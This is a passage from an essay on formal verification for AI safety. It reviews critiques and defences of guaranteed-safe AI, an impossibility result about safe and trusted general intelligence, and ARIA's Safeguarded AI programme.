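In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known about the practical limits of verification for decades, and doubts that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knows of.

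*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates the objection about world models. It says the model need not describe the whole world and, where possible, should cautiously allow for more outcomes than can really occur. A supporter commenting on Dickson's essay argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. The traffic lights that learn only how to mix two stable rules are a small example.

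The threshold in Nagaraj's paper is correct for the paper's equation, but it disappears if the direction of the coupling changes. We can therefore learn little about real models from the proof until somebody measures that direction. Anyone can find this weakness, though, because the paper states its assumptions as equations. A general assurance that the models had been tested together would have been harder to examine.

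Some results suggest that the most ambitious guarantees are impossible. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that strict versions of safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human capability. Their result does not rule out proving that a particular group of agents stays within stated limits, which is a much weaker guarantee.

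The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical assurance for AI. ARIA (2025) says it dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than it had expected. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* now describes tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified products, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Computer programs and circuit designs are easier to prove things about than a group of learning models, because they already have exact descriptions that a verifier can use.
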